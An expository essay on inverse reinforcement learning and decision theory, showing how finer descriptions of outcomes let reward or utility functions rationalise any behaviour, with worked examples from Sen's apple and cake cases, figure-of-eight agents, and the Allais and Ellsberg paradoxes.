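# Inferring reward functions from behaviour when outcomes can be described as finely as one likes

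## Outcomes, reward functions and what it means to identify one

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent, such as a person, an animal or a machine, wants from what it does. Researchers assume that the agent is trying to get a high score, watch it act, and look for a scoring rule that explains its behaviour. They first have to decide what the rule may give points for, and that choice matters a good deal.

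In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who, out of good manners, takes nothing when the basket holds one apple, but would have taken one if it had held two. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote Sen's example at length in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. The case raises the question of whether getting the last apple and getting one of two apples are the same outcome.

Let $x$ be taking nothing, $y$ taking a particular apple and $z$ taking another. A choice function $C$ lists what she picks from each menu, so $C(\{x,y\})=\{x\}$ and $C(\{x,y,z\})=\{y\}$. She takes nothing when $y$ is the only apple on offer, but takes $y$ when $z$ is there too. This breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of consistency in economics, and no fixed ranking of $x$ and $y$ can produce it. But if "the last apple" and "one apple of several" are different outcomes,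 an ordinary ranking fits both choices. Sen himself concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without asking what the chooser was trying to do.

### Outcomes and utility

An outcome is whatever a utility or reward function assigns a number to. Formally, outcomes are the cells of a partition, which divides the set of all full descriptions of how things might go so that every description falls in exactly one cell. A refinement splits at least one old cell (a coarse outcome) into several and never merges old cells or parts of different ones. In the apple case, the coarse partition has two cells, "apple" and "nothing", and splitting each by the number of apples in the basket gives four.

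A preference relation records, for pairs of outcomes, which one the agent holds to be at least as good as the other. It is an ordering if it compares every pair and is transitive, meaning that if $a$ is at least as good as $b$ and $b$ as $c$, then $a$ is at least as good as $c$. A utility function $u$ gives each outcome a number, higher for better. When the agent is unsure what will happen and outcome $o$ has probability $p(o)$, the expected utility is

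$$\sum_o p(o)\,u(o),$$

and the theory describes the agent as choosing whatever makes this sum largest. Adding a constant to $u$, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes none of the choices.

To fit the guest's choices on the coarse partition, $u$ would have to satisfy both $u(\text{apple}) > u(\text{nothing})$ and $u(\text{nothing}) > u(\text{apple})$, which is impossible. On the fine partition, $u$ fits if it assigns 2 to taking an apple from a basket of two, 1 to taking nothing from either basket, and 0 to taking the last apple.

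Any utility function on coarse outcomes can be carried over to finer ones by giving each piece the number that the whole had, but a utility function on the fine outcomes usually has no coarse counterpart. Refining outcomes therefore never removes a candidate explanation of someone's behaviour and normally adds some. There is also no mathematical point at which refinement has to stop, so one could go on splitting outcomes by who was watching, or by what the guest ate yesterday. There are serious reasons for some of these splits. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that preferences may be sensitive to the process of choosing, including who chooses. Such preferences cannot be represented if outcomes are described without the process.

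### Decisions in sequence

Most of the literature on inferring rewards deals with agents that act repeatedly, and the standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has these parts:

- a set $S$ of states and a set $A$ of actions;
- transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
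- a reward function $R$, for now written $R(s,a)$.

"Markov" means that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of what comes next. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. An environment is an MDP without its reward function.

The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on, $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\mid s_0=s\right]$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For the best possible policy the two satisfy the Bellman equation:

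$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s'),\qquad V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, assuming the agent acts optimally from then on. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution.

For the apple bowl, let the state be the number of apples (2, 1 or 0) and the actions be "take" and "leave". Give reward 1 for taking from a bowl of two, $-1$ for taking the last apple and 0 for everything else, with $\gamma=0.9$. With one apple left, taking is worth $-1$ and leaving is worth 0, so $V^*(1)=0$. With two, taking is worth $1+0.9\times 0=1$, while leaving is worth $0.9\times 1=0.9$ because it delays the same reward by a turn. The best policy is therefore to take the first apple and leave the second.

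It is an assumption that a discounted sum of rewards can represent what an agent wants. University of Edinburgh course slides (2025) list five conditions for this, taken from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by Bowling and colleagues. Four are familiar from expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, concerns how the agent treats delay.

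### What a reward can attach to

In a sequential problem the question about the apple becomes a question about the arguments of $R$. Researchers use four levels.

| Level | Notation | An outcome in the bowl example |
|---|---|---|
| State | $R(s)$ | The bowl holds one apple |
| State and action | $R(s,a)$ | She reaches for the last apple |
| State, action and next state | $R(s,a,s')$ | She reaches for the last apple and drops it back in the bowl |
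| Whole history | $R(h)$ | She takes the last apple, having also taken the one before |

A history is the full sequence of states and actions up to a given moment. Each level in the table is a partition of histories that refines the one above it. For example, $R(s)$ must assign the same number to all histories that end in the same state, while $R(h)$ can assign a different number to every history.

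Describing outcomes at a different level can change the explanation for the same behaviour. The guest's policy was optimal for a reward on states and actions that penalised taking the last apple. It is also optimal for a reward on states alone that gives 1 for every turn on which the bowl holds exactly one apple and 0 otherwise. Under the second reward, she leaves the last apple because she likes the bowl to hold exactly one, not out of politeness.

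A reward $R(s,a,s')$ can always be averaged over the next state to give a reward $R(s,a)$, but Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the average is right for only one set of transition probabilities. Suppose getting hold of the apple is worth 1 and fumbling it is worth $-1$. With a 10% chance of fumbling, reaching is worth 0.8 on average. If the apples are wet and the chance rises to 50%, reaching is worth 0, and anyone still using 0.8 as the reward for reaching will predict her behaviour wrongly.

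Reward functions can express many more tasks when outcomes are whole histories. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied three ways of specifying a task: as a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ordering of behaviours, or a partial ordering of trajectories, which are paths through the environment. They proved that each way can specify tasks that no Markov reward function captures. An example of the first type is "order the same dish at both dinners", where the state records only which dinner it is. If a reward makes fish-then-fish and meat-then-meat both optimal, it must make fish and meat equally good at each dinner. Fish-then-meat is then optimal too, even though it violates the instruction.

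The remedy is to have the second state record what the agent ordered at the first dinner, so that the reward function can reward repeating the order. Any reward on histories can be turned into a reward on states this way, if the states record enough of the past. So whoever chooses the states has already decided how finely to distinguish outcomes, whether or not they thought of it as a decision about values.

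### Agents that do not always pick the best action

An agent that follows the Bellman equation exactly will typically use a single action in each state. Real people in the same recorded situation do different things, and a model that gives some of their choices probability zero cannot learn from them. The usual repair is the softmax policy, which takes better actions more often:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(Q(s,a')/\lambda\right)}.$$

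Here $Q$ solves a "soft" Bellman equation, in which a smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the amount of noise. If two actions have values 2 and 1, the agent takes the better one about 73% of the time at $\lambda=1$, about 52% at $\lambda=10$, and almost always at $\lambda=0.1$. (Skalse and Abate also treat a close relative, the Boltzmann-rational policy, which puts the ordinary $Q^*$ into the same exponential formula.)

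*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at these equations separately and interpret them differently. In the economists' interpretation, the agent always takes the action it most prefers, but part of its preferences is hidden from the observer and varies from one occasion to the next. In the machine-learning interpretation, the agent has a direct preference for randomising. Both interpretations give the same choice probabilities, so no amount of choice data could distinguish them.

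### Why anyone wants the reward

Stuart Russell posed the problem of IRL to machine-learning researchers in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng formalised it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the basic form of the problem, an observer knows the environment and the agent's policy, or a sample of trajectories, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL to acquire a skill by watching someone who has it, and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing optimal control.

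A machine that only needs to do what the expert did can copy the expert's policy without inferring a reward. But a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, may make the copied policy useless, while the reward still applies and the learner can use it to work out a new policy. Arora and Doshi (2018) credit Russell with this argument in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists know a version of it as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who observed in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the conditions they face change.

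Rawat and Rust give the example of car taxes in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars. The rate has varied little, so past behaviour gives almost no direct evidence of what Danes would do under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred preferences from behaviour under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates.

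AI research provides a further motive for inferring reward functions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that should serve a person's reward function but doesn't know at first what it is.

### Fit, uniqueness and faithfulness

"Can one infer the reward from the behaviour?" runs together three questions that need separate answers.

A reward function fits behaviour if it rationalises the behaviour, that is, makes it optimal. This test is uninformative because a constant reward makes every policy optimal. A stricter test requires every deviation to do worse, and whether any reward can pass it depends on how finely outcomes are described. Suppose the guest always takes her apple with the left hand, and the state records only the number of apples. No reward on states can make the left hand strictly better than the right, because both leave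 the same number of apples, but a reward on states and actions can. If outcomes are described finely enough, any deterministic behaviour is strictly optimal under some reward.

The reward function that fits an agent's behaviour is never strictly unique, because its units and zero point can be changed without affecting the behaviour. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) on four states differ only in this way from rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call two reward functions on the same states behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states. On their definition, an algorithm succeeds at identification if it returns any reward function behaviourally equivalent to the true one. The exception is when the true reward is constant, in which case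 the algorithm may return any answer because every policy is then optimal.

The ambiguity that remains after this allowance is real. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general reason: if two rewards lead to the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, they produce identical data, and no estimator can separate them however long the observer watches. The amount of ambiguity again depends on the level of description. Ng and Russell analysed rewards on states, Cao and colleagues rewards on states and actions, and Skalse and Abate rewards that also depend on the next state, so their answers are not directly comparable. The amount also depends on the purpose, because a reward is identifiable if the data determine it up to changes that do not matter for the intended use. A person who wants predictions for a new environment can tolerate fewer changes than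 one who will stay in the old one.

An inferred reward is faithful if it is what the agent cares about. Skalse and Abate note that faithfulness hardly matters for imitation, where a fictitious reward is good enough if it reproduces the behaviour well, but is essential for understanding an agent's preferences. A reward can fit the behaviour perfectly, and be the only one in its class that does, without being faithful. For example, suppose a commuter avoids a bridge because she wrongly believes it is closed. If the model doesn't represent her beliefs, the fitted reward will show a dislike of bridges. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL in transport research, warns that the learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints when the modeller omits relevant states.

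The agent's competence raises the same difficulty. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong one who wants to lose. Behaviour depends on both the reward and the planner, the process (rational or biased) that turns the reward into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer who does not know how rational the agent is cannot identify its reward from its policy alone.

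## How any behaviour can be made optimal

A constant reward, such as 0 for every action, makes any policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), calls such solutions "silly", but they meet the definition. They work even when the partition of outcomes has a single cell, "whatever happened".

Zero is a safer constant reward than any other. If the process runs forever, a reward of 1 per step gives every policy the same total, which is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. But if the agent can end the process, a policy that stops at once earns 1 and a policy that never stops earns 10, so the constant reward favours policies that run longer.

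A reward function strictly rationalises a policy if every deviation from the policy does worse, and weakly rationalises it if it only makes the policy optimal. A deviation means taking, after some history, an action that the policy would not take there. The interesting claim concerns strict rationalisation.

### The indicator reward

Let $\pi$ be a deterministic policy that gives one action $\pi(h)$ after every history $h$, and suppose for now that the process never ends. Define the indicator reward

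$$R_\pi(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Then $\pi$ is optimal after every history, and any other action is worth exactly 1 less than the action $\pi$ would take.

The reward on each step is at most 1, so no policy can have a value above $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that follows $\pi$ receives 1 on every step and so reaches this maximum. An agent that departs from $\pi$ after $h$ receives 0 on that step. The best it can do afterwards is return to $\pi$, which is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the next step on and therefore $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ now, 1 less than the maximum.

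By the same reasoning, the value of every other policy is $1/(1-\gamma)$ minus the expected number of deviations from $\pi$, where a deviation $t$ steps ahead counts as $\gamma^t$. $R_\pi$ can depend only on the current state and action if $\pi$ depends only on the current state, but it usually has to depend on the past if $\pi$ does.

The proof does not use the transition probabilities, so $R_\pi$ makes $\pi$ optimal whatever the actions lead to. An agent with this reward would act the same way if left and right swapped destinations, or if one of them led off a cliff, provided it survived the fall and could keep collecting reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use $R_\pi$ in their argument about irrational agents, and it also appears in the debate over whether consistent choices would show that an AI system has goals.

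Rewarding a policy's action in each state with a positive number, and every other action with 0, makes the policy optimal if the number is the same in every state, but can fail if it varies. Cao and colleagues omit this condition when they remark in passing that, once the observer knows the optimal action in each state, any positive reward for it will do. Suppose there are two rooms and the policy is to stay put in either. Staying earns 1 per turn in the first room and 100 in the second, and moving earns 0. At a discount of 0.9, staying in the first room forever is worth 10, while moving to the second and staying there is worth $0.9\times 1000=900$. The agent should move, so this reward does not make the policy optimal.

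The claim that every deviation does worse has to apply action by action. Abel and colleagues compare policies by their value from the start state, and on that measure a deviation can do equally well. In one of their examples, the agent starts in the first of two states and can never reach the second, so two policies that differ only in the second state have the same value from the start under any reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses this case. Describing outcomes more finely would not help, because the two policies never produce different histories. The indicator reward still distinguishes the actions, because if someone put the agent in the second state, the policy's action there would be worth 10 and the other 9.

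### An agent that alternates

Suppose an agent walks round a figure-of-eight track. It keeps returning to the same junction, where it alternates between turning left and turning right.

Let the state record only that the agent is at the junction. A reward on this coarse state and the action consists of two numbers, $\ell$ for turning left and $r$ for turning right. Alternating, starting with a left turn, is worth

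$$\ell+\gamma r+\gamma^2\ell+\gamma^3 r+\dots=\frac{\ell+\gamma r}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Suppose turning left gives a reward of $\ell$ and turning right gives $r$. With $\gamma=0.9$, always turning left has a return of $10\ell$, always turning right has a return of $10r$, and alternating, starting with left, has a return of $\tfrac{10}{19}(10\ell)+\tfrac{9}{19}(10r)$. This is a weighted average of the first two returns, so it is below the larger one unless $\ell=r$. For example, if left gives 1 and right gives 0, always turning left returns 10 and alternating returns about 5.26. If both give 1, alternating returns 10, but so do always turning left, always turning right and tossing a coin at every visit. A reward that depends only on the coarse state and action can therefore make alternation tie for optimal, but never make it the only optimal behaviour.

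Now suppose the state also records the previous turn, which is set to right at the start. The reward is 1 for turning the opposite way to last time and 0 for repeating a turn. The value $V$ of always alternating satisfies $V=1+0.9V$, so $V=10$. An agent that repeats one turn and then goes back to alternating gets $0+0.9\times 10=9$. Before the state was refined, alternating could at best equal always turning left, which now earns 1 on the first turn and nothing afterwards.

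This case needs only a small refinement, because the reward has to distinguish two kinds of visit to the junction and can ignore everything else in the agent's past. Researchers often write such rewards as a reward machine, which moves between a few nodes as events occur and gives rewards that depend on the node. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies how to recover a reward machine from behaviour when the observer sees neither the rewards nor the nodes. The paper calls the problem ill-posed because several reward machines can make the same policy optimal, and it defines a minimal machine as one with the fewest nodes among those that lead to the same behaviour after every history. Two nodes are enough for alternation, one for "last turned left" and one for "last turned right".

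### When the process can end

The proof above assumes that the process goes on forever. Without that assumption, the indicator reward can fail, because a deviation may give the agent more time to collect rewards.

A policy might stop at once but walk on forever if it ever got past the start. Under the indicator reward, stopping earns 1 and ends the process. Walking past the start earns 0 on that step and 1 on every later step, because the policy is to walk from then on. At a discount of 0.9, walking is worth $0.9\times 10=9$, nine times as much as stopping, even though the reward was built to make stopping optimal.

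The repair is to pay 0 for good after any deviation:

$$R'_\pi(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\text{ and the agent has followed }\pi\text{ throughout }h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Walking past the start is now worth 0 and stopping is still worth 1. In general, an agent that has followed $\pi$ so far gets at least 1 by continuing and nothing by deviating. However, every action earns 0 after a deviation, so $R'_\pi$ no longer determines what the agent does from then on. It strictly rationalises the behaviour that $\pi$ would actually produce, but only weakly rationalises the rest of the policy. The reward must also depend on whether the agent has ever deviated, even when $\pi$ itself needs no memory.

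*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses a reward of this kind to argue that a suitable reward function for an AI agent must exist. The paper defines $H$ as the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. The agent receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history belongs to $H$. According to the paper, an optimal policy then stays in $H$ with certainty as long as $H$ is not empty. That condition is slightly too weak, because if $H$ contained only histories in which a coin lands heads, no policy could be sure of staying in it. The argument works if at least one policy keeps the agent in $H$ whatever happens.

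A different repair, which avoids the drawbacks of $R'_\pi$, gives reward 0 to the actions the policy takes and $-1$ to all others. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses it to prove that any policy is optimal under some reward. No policy can be worth more than 0, and following $\pi$ is worth exactly 0 however long the process lasts. In the example, stopping is worth 0 and walking $-1$ at the start, and these values are swapped everywhere past it. A deterministic policy is thus strictly optimal at every point, including after deviations, and the reward needs no memory beyond what the policy itself uses. The penalties can differ from state to state, because following the policy earns 0 from every state, so deviating to reach another state gains nothing.

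The penalty is the indicator reward with 1 subtracted at every step. If the process never ends, this lowers every policy's value by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If the process can end, the subtraction lowers the value of policies that make it last longer by more, which removes the incentive to prolong it.

### Policies that randomise

So far $\pi$ has been deterministic. A policy that randomises can be optimal for an ordinary reward maximiser only if all the actions it chooses between are equally good. But then always taking one of those actions would be just as good, so the reward rationalises the randomising only weakly. As Rawat and Rust put it, a mixed strategy "cannot be optimal in general".

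For an agent with a softmax policy, the equivalent of the indicator reward is the logarithm of the policy:

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

To check this, suppose that $V(s)=0$ in every state. The soft Bellman equation then gives

$$Q(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+\gamma\cdot 0=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

and putting this into the formula for the value gives

$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\left(\log\pi(a\mid s)\right)=\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\lambda\log 1=0,$$

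as supposed. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution, so this is it. The softmax formula then returns $\exp(\log\pi(a\mid s))$, which is $\pi(a\mid s)$ again.

Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the agent at the junction alternates 80% of the time and repeats its last turn the other 20%. The reward is $\log 0.8\approx -0.22$ for alternating and $\log 0.2\approx -1.61$ for repeating. An observer using the coarse state would see left and right about equally often and assign both turns a reward of $\log 0.5\approx -0.69$. An agent with that reward would choose left or right with equal probability, regardless of its last turn.

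The log-policy reward is also strict. A softmax agent behaves as if it received, on each step, its reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its action probabilities, a measure of how random they are. Under the log-policy reward, an agent that uses $\pi$ has an expected reward that exactly cancels this bonus, so its total is 0. For an agent that uses other probabilities $\pi'$, the two together come to

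$$-\lambda\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Any departure from $\pi$ therefore lowers the agent's expected reward, much as it did under the penalty of $-1$. If the agent tossed a fair coin at every visit instead of alternating 80% of the time, it would lose about 0.22 per turn, or 2.2 in total with a discount factor of 0.9.

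The formula requires every action to have positive probability, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. No finite reward makes a softmax agent deterministic, though large penalties bring it close. To make the agent repeat a turn only once in a thousand visits, the reward for repeating must be about 6.9 below the reward for alternating.

The log-policy reward belongs to a larger family that Cao and colleagues describe in full. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, first estimate the policy from data and then compute a reward from it. For the log-policy reward, the second step only changes the notation, because someone who knows the reward and $\lambda$ can recover the policy by taking exponentials but learns nothing else about the agent.

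### What the proof needs

The construction requires that the reward can depend on the action or the history and can take any form.

Without the first, a reward that depends only on the agent's place cannot strictly rationalise any behaviour at the junction, just as no reward on the number of apples could favour the dinner guest's left hand. If the reward may also depend on the action, it can strictly rationalise "always left" but not alternation, as the calculation above showed. Strictly rationalising alternation requires a reward that depends on the past, or a state that records enough of it.

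The second freedom, letting the reward depend on the combination of the two turns, is easier to overlook. If the state still records the previous turn but the reward must be a sum of $f$, which depends on the previous turn, and $g$, which depends on the current one, then a left turn earns $g(\text{left})$ at once and $f(\text{left})$ on the next visit, when it has become the previous turn. At a discount of 0.9, a left turn is worth $g(\text{left})+0.9f(\text{left})$ whenever it happens. Each turn again has a fixed worth, as it did on the coarse state, so even with the finer description alternation can at best tie with "always left".

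Restrictions like this are common in practice. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* handles very large state spaces with linear approximations, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features the researcher chooses. If the features are "previous turn was left" and "current turn is left", no choice of weights strictly rationalises alternation. Adding the feature "the two turns differ" makes this possible, but the researcher has to think of it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* similarly qualifies its existence proof by noting that a learned reward model may lack the capacity to represent the required reward, or may need an unreasonable amount of data to learn it.

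Limits on the size of the reward matter less. Armstrong and Mindermann allow only rewards between $-1$ and 1. The indicator reward stays within this range, but the log-policy reward may not. If both turns lead back to the same recorded state, their values differ only by the difference in their rewards, which is at most 2. A softmax agent with $\lambda=1$ can then choose either turn at most 88% of the time, so no permitted reward fits an agent that turns left on 99% of its visits.

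Finally, the result applies to a single policy. There may be no reward that makes every policy in a chosen set optimal and all others suboptimal, as the dinner example in the previous section showed. Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

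### One run and a whole policy

The theorem starts from the full policy, which gives the agent's action after every history, including histories that never happen. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows this policy, as do Ng and Russell for their first two algorithms. An observer of a single run sees only the actions the agent took after the histories that occurred in that run.

Suppose the observer watches ten turns at the junction. There is one possible history before the first turn, two before the second, four before the third, and so on, which makes 1,023 in all. The observer sees what the agent does after ten of these histories, but not what it would do after the other 1,013. Even if the observer assumes that the agent never randomises, $2^{1013}$ policies for those ten turns fit the run, and each has its own indicator reward that strictly rationalises it. A reward of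 1 for each step that matches the observed run, and 0 from the first mismatch onwards, also makes the run strictly optimal, but it doesn't determine what the agent would have done after any other history.

These policies can differ in ways that matter. An agent that has turned left, right, left, right may be following the rule "turn the opposite way to last time" or the rule "turn left on odd visits and right on even ones". The two rules agree as long as nothing disturbs the agent. But if a fallen branch blocks the right-hand path on the sixth visit and forces the agent left, then on the seventh visit the agent turns right under the first rule and left under the second. An observer could tell which rule the agent follows from the full policy, which specifies what the agent does after being forced left, but not from an undisturbed run of any length.

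A single run may also leave open whether the agent randomises. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose a turn at every visit has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten alternating turns that start with a left. Observers usually estimate a randomising policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. Cao and colleagues note that these frequencies converge to the true probabilities if every state keeps recurring. But when each state is a whole history, no state occurs twice in the same run, so the observer cannot estimate the probabilities this way from one run. The observer can restart the agent many times, or treat some histories as the same, for example all those that end in a left turn. With the second approach, ten alternating turns give nine observations of what the agent does after a known turn, and in all nine it turns the other way. These observations are evidence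 about the agent's policy only if nothing earlier in the history affects its choice.

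## Redescribing outcomes to save the axioms of choice

Economists and philosophers argued about how finely to describe outcomes long before machine-learning researchers took up reward inference. They started from cases in which a sensible person's choices seem to break an axiom, a basic condition that decision theory places on rational choice. One can respond by giving up the axiom, calling the person irrational, or describing the outcomes more finely until the conflict disappears.

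### Slices of cake

*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) gives the example of a guest who takes a slice of cake before someone else does. Call the slices $x$, $y$ and $z$, from smallest to largest. When all three are on the plate she takes $y$, but when only $x$ and $y$ are there she takes $x$. She wants as much cake as she can have without taking the largest slice.

Her choices violate the contraction condition, also called Chernoff's condition or property α. If someone chooses an option from a menu, she must still choose it from any smaller menu that contains it:

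$$\text{if } B\subseteq A,\ a\in B \text{ and } a\in C(A),\ \text{then } a\in C(B).$$

The guest violates the condition by choosing $y$ from $\{x,y,z\}$ but not from $\{x,y\}$. The condition is very weak. Anyone who picks the best option by some fixed comparison of pairs will satisfy it, because an option that beats all the others still beats those that remain when some are removed. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) point out in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that this holds even if the comparison is not transitive.

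We can remove the violation by including what she leaves for the other person in the description of each outcome. From the plate of two she then chooses "$x$ for her, $y$ for the other", and from the plate of three "$y$ for her, $x$ or $z$ for the other". The two menus now have no outcome in common, so the smaller is no longer part of the larger and the condition does not apply.

Another way is to name each slice by its rank, so that she takes the second-largest slice both times. "Second-largest, largest" is a subset of "smallest, second-largest, largest", so the condition applies and she satisfies it. Baccelli and Mongin are therefore wrong to write that this also makes the menus incomparable. Naming by rank is not strictly a refinement, though, because it gives two different slices the same name. It also implies that she doesn't care how much cake she gets.

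A genuine refinement can fit both choices by adding to each slice's description whether it is the largest on the plate. Let a slice's utility be its size, unless it is the largest, in which case its utility is lower than any other slice's. This account could still turn out to be wrong. Suppose she took $y$ from $\{x,y,z\}$ and $x$ from $\{x,y,w\}$, where $w$ is bigger than $z$. Neither $x$ nor $y$ is the largest slice on either plate, so no utility function on these outcomes would fit.

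*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) describes the whole range of such redescriptions. For each option, the analyst decides which menus make a relevant difference to choosing it, and splits the option accordingly. If no menu makes a difference, the original description remains. If every menu does, each option's description includes the full menu, and choices logically cannot violate any of the usual consistency conditions.

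Choices can also depend on the menu because the chooser learns something from it. In a second example of Sen's, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea at his home, but would stay away if he offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish this from the cake case. The guest's rule about the largest slice refers to the plate itself, whereas the woman learns something about her host from the offer of cocaine that she would care about however she found out.

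Sen did not want to rescue the contraction condition. Jullien (2013), in *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*, quotes him dismissing definitions of this kind as "quite hopeless" for comparing choices across menus, because the definitions change with the menu. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think redescription supports Sen's view that choices alone cannot show whether someone is consistent. An analyst must know that the guest cares about manners, and what good manners require, before deciding which facts to add to the descriptions of the slices.

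### Allais's lotteries

The French economist Maurice Allais published his challenge to expected utility in 1953. It consists of two choices between lotteries, with prizes in millions of francs. The first is between A, which pays 100 for certain, and B, which gives a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between C, an 11% chance of 100, and D, a 10% chance of 500. An urn with 100 numbered balls can produce all four:

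| Lottery | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A and D, because an extra 1% chance of nothing matters a great deal when the alternative is a certain fortune, and much less when the chance of nothing is already about 90%. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais was making an argument about "the rational man", although later researchers mostly treated the case as a finding about how people behave.

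No utility function on amounts of money fits both choices. Choosing A over B requires

$$u(100)>0.10\,u(500)+0.89\,u(100)+0.01\,u(0),$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(100)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(100)>0.10\,u(500)+0.01\,u(0).$$

Choosing D over C requires

$$0.10\,u(500)+0.90\,u(0)>0.11\,u(100)+0.89\,u(0),$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ leaves the opposite inequality. If $u(0)=0$ and $u(500)=1$, for example, $u(100)$ would have to be both above and below 10/11.

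In the urn version, the choices break what Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two options give the same outcome in some states of the world, changing that shared outcome should not change which option a person prefers. A and B both pay 100 on balls 12–100. Replace that 100 with 0 and they become C and D. (For lotteries without an urn, the corresponding axiom is independence. It is not quite the same, though philosophers often treat the two as one.)

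The redescription makes regret part of the outcome. Someone who chose B and drew ball 11 would regret having turned down a certain 100. The argument is that someone who chose D and drew ball 11 would feel less regret, because they would probably have got nothing anyway. The zero under B therefore becomes "0 with regret", with its own utility $r$. Let $u(100)=0.9$. Then D is worth 0.100 and C 0.099, while A is worth 0.9 and B is worth $0.901+0.01r$. If $r$ is below $-0.1$, the person maximises expected utility by choosing A and D. The sure-thing principle no longer applies, because B and D now have different outcomes on ball 11.

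Some decision theorists have also suspected that describing outcomes only in terms of money leaves too much out. David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) explores this possibility by adding regret to the description, for a decision maker who will give up some money to avoid it.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 case concerns unknown probabilities. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each either black or yellow. Ellsberg would rather bet 100 dollars on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If people bet on whatever they think more likely, the first preference implies $P(\text{red})>P(\text{black})$. The second implies $P(\text{black})+P(\text{yellow})>P(\text{red})+P(\text{yellow})$, and hence $P(\text{black})>P(\text{red})$. Ellsberg explained that he preferred bets with known odds, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black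 or yellow".

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), the philosopher Richard Bradley adds to each outcome the chance the bettor had of winning. Winning a bet on black when the urn held two black balls, a 2/3 chance, is then a different outcome from winning when it held only one. With these outcomes, Ellsberg's choices no longer conflict with the sure-thing principle.

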